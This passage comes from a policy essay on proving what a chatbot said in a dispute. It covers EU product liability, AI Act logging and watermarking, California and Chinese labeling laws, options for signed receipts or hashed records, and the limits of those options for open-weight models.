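The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability may do more for people whom AI injures. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and defines software as a product. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can rebut this. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively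 difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies can't use contracts to limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect. Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It could help a family in a case like the Raines', but not the refund customer, who lost only money, or most people with damaged reputations. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act lets companies delete logs after six months unless another law sets a different period. The presumption applies to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that lawfully deleted a chat can probably avoid it.

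Labeling laws are meant instead to tell people that AI made something. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that machines can detect. Providers of older systems had until December 2. A voluntary code explains how to comply, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* also lists OpenAI.

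For images and other files, the code requires metadata with a digital signature and a timestamp. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says only C2PA currently meets this description. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code relies on watermarks and exempts text under 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). That exemption would cover the chatbot's ten-word promise of a refund.

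Longer text is only somewhat better protected. OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). A watermark can also exaggerate the model's contribution. Anthropic's marks text that Claude only proofread (Stan, 2026, *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*). If Claude corrected the spelling in a libelous letter, the mark might make Claude look like the letter's author.

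The law firm PLMJ notes that, under the code, a detection service can export a signed result with a hash and a time-stamp. This resembles a receipt, but it would show when someone tested the text, not when the model wrote it. The code also restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists.

California's SB 942 requires large providers to embed their name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier in AI-generated images, video and audio. It does not cover text. China's labeling rules cover text, but for a chatbot they mostly require a visible notice that AI wrote the answer. The provider's name or code goes in file metadata.

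| Law | Applies from | Identifies the provider or model? | Proves exact words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually, through whoever holds the log | No duty to record them |
| AI Act, marking | August 2026, or December 2026 for older systems | Often the provider, through its detector | Not for chat text |
| EU product liability | Products released after December 8, 2026 | Through evidence that a court orders | Only if the company kept them |
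| California, SB 942 | August 2026 | Provider, system and version | No, because it excludes text |
| China, labeling | September 2025 | Provider, for files | No |

### Four possible rules

A law aimed at disputes over a chatbot's exact words could take several forms. Each should apply to the business that offers the chatbot to users, because that business sends the final text. The developer could then sign what it supplied to that business.

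| Rule | Cost | Privacy | Coverage | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts on request | Low | Good, since users choose | Only users who ask in time | Hide the button or delete chats quickly |
| A signature on every output | Low per answer, but every service must manage keys | Makes any leaked chat easier to prove genuine | All hosted services | Leave the system prompt or warning out of the signature |
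| Hashes lodged with a third party | Low, plus the cost of an independent body | Good with secret random values, but hashes are permanent | Every conversation the provider reports | Leave some conversations out |
| No signing duty, but missing logs count against the company | Storage and legal fees | Poor, since it rewards keeping chats | Only disputes that reach a court or regulator | Alter unsigned logs |

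**Receipts on request** would suit the refund customer if she could ask for one after the conversation ended, since she has no reason to want one until the shop refuses her refund, possibly weeks later. The law would therefore need to make the shop keep the chat for a minimum period, perhaps 90 days, and sign a copy if she asked during that time. A dishonest shop could still alter the chat before signing it, but it would then have signed a false record that her screenshot or the developer's log might contradict. The rule would hardly help someone defamed in a stranger's chat, who cannot ask for a receipt.

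**A signature on every output** removes the risk of asking for one too late. The refund customer's app would save the receipt automatically, before the shop had any reason to lie. The signatures would need little storage. Under the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's newer standards, each takes 2,420 bytes, so a billion answers a day would add about 2.4 terabytes daily, less than one ordinary hard drive holds. Small shops would probably leave the work to whoever supplied their chatbot software. The stranger who received the defamatory answer would also have a receipt to pass on, but might not notice that the answer was false or care enough to tell the victim.

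The loss of privacy would mostly affect people who never have a dispute, because signed records would make their leaked chats harder to deny. Even the European marking code, whose records contain much less information, has raised privacy concerns. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, complained about an earlier draft of the code because people disagree about which information in signed metadata counts as personal data.

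**Hashes deposited with a third party** would mainly prevent backdating. A provider that combined its receipts in a Merkle tree and deposited the root every hour would send 768 bytes a day (24 hashes of 32 bytes). The refund customer would still need her receipt and the conversation. This rule would help a defamed person more than signatures alone would, because an auditor could tell if conversations were missing from a search, though not what they contained.

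According to Mondaq, an earlier draft of the European marking code suggested logging or fingerprinting text so that people could later verify which system produced it. The final code makes both optional. A provider's own database would also be weaker evidence than hashes held by someone else.

**Counting missing logs against the company** works without new cryptography. If the refund customer had a believable screenshot and the shop could not produce the chat, the judge would presume that she was right. She would need some evidence first, or anyone with a forged screenshot could beat an honest shop that had deleted its logs. The rule also needs a fixed retention period. Without one, a cautious company would keep every chat forever, while a company that could persuade judges that it never kept chats might escape the presumption. This rule would favor claimants more than current practice in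 American federal courts, which generally let a jury assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent.

This rule is the only one of the four that would give a defamed person much help in court. They could ask for a search of the company's logs without the stranger's cooperation, and the company would suffer if it had destroyed the logs too soon. They would still need enough evidence to start, such as a friend who had seen the accusation. Since nobody outside the company holds a signed copy, they would also have to trust that the logs were unaltered.

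For a dispute like the refund, receipts on request with a short retention period seem to offer the best balance. They give the customer most of the benefit of universal signing without creating proof of everyone else's conversations. A penalty for missing logs would then deter the shop from deleting the chat early. Neither rule resolves the case of the stranger's chat unless other people's conversations are also kept. A duty to count repeated accusations after a complaint would be less intrusive.

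### Models that anyone can run

A developer that publishes its model's weights can sign them, but it cannot sign what the model later writes on other people's hardware. The developer never sees that output, and if it included its secret key with the download, anyone could extract the key and sign any text.

This matters little to the refund customer. If the shop runs an open model, the shop made the promise and can sign it. A law that required signatures only from developers would not cover this chatbot, and would give businesses that don't want records a reason to switch to an open model. That is another argument for placing the duty on whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

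A requirement to keep signed records would be harder to apply to the stranger's chat. Someone who runs a model on a home computer may have no log, and no company could search for one. If the model falsely accuses someone of a crime and the user publishes the accusation, the victim can sue the user, but if the user only repeats it to an employer, the victim may never learn where it came from. Requiring everyone to log their private use of a downloaded model would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce.

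Developers could try to build a watermark into the weights, but people who can change the weights can often weaken or remove it. WITNESS wanted stronger requirements for open-weight models in the European marking code, but according to Freshfields, the final version softened its requirements for model-level marking.

Product liability can still apply without a signature. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software only when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that gives its weights away to attract business may therefore remain liable for defects in them. A business that substantially modifies a model outside the original developer's control and offers it to others counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. If someone retrains an open model to spread lies about a rival, the original developer has a good reason to disown the result. The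 developer has a much weaker reason to disown dangerous medical advice from the unmodified model, because anyone can download the same weights and test them.
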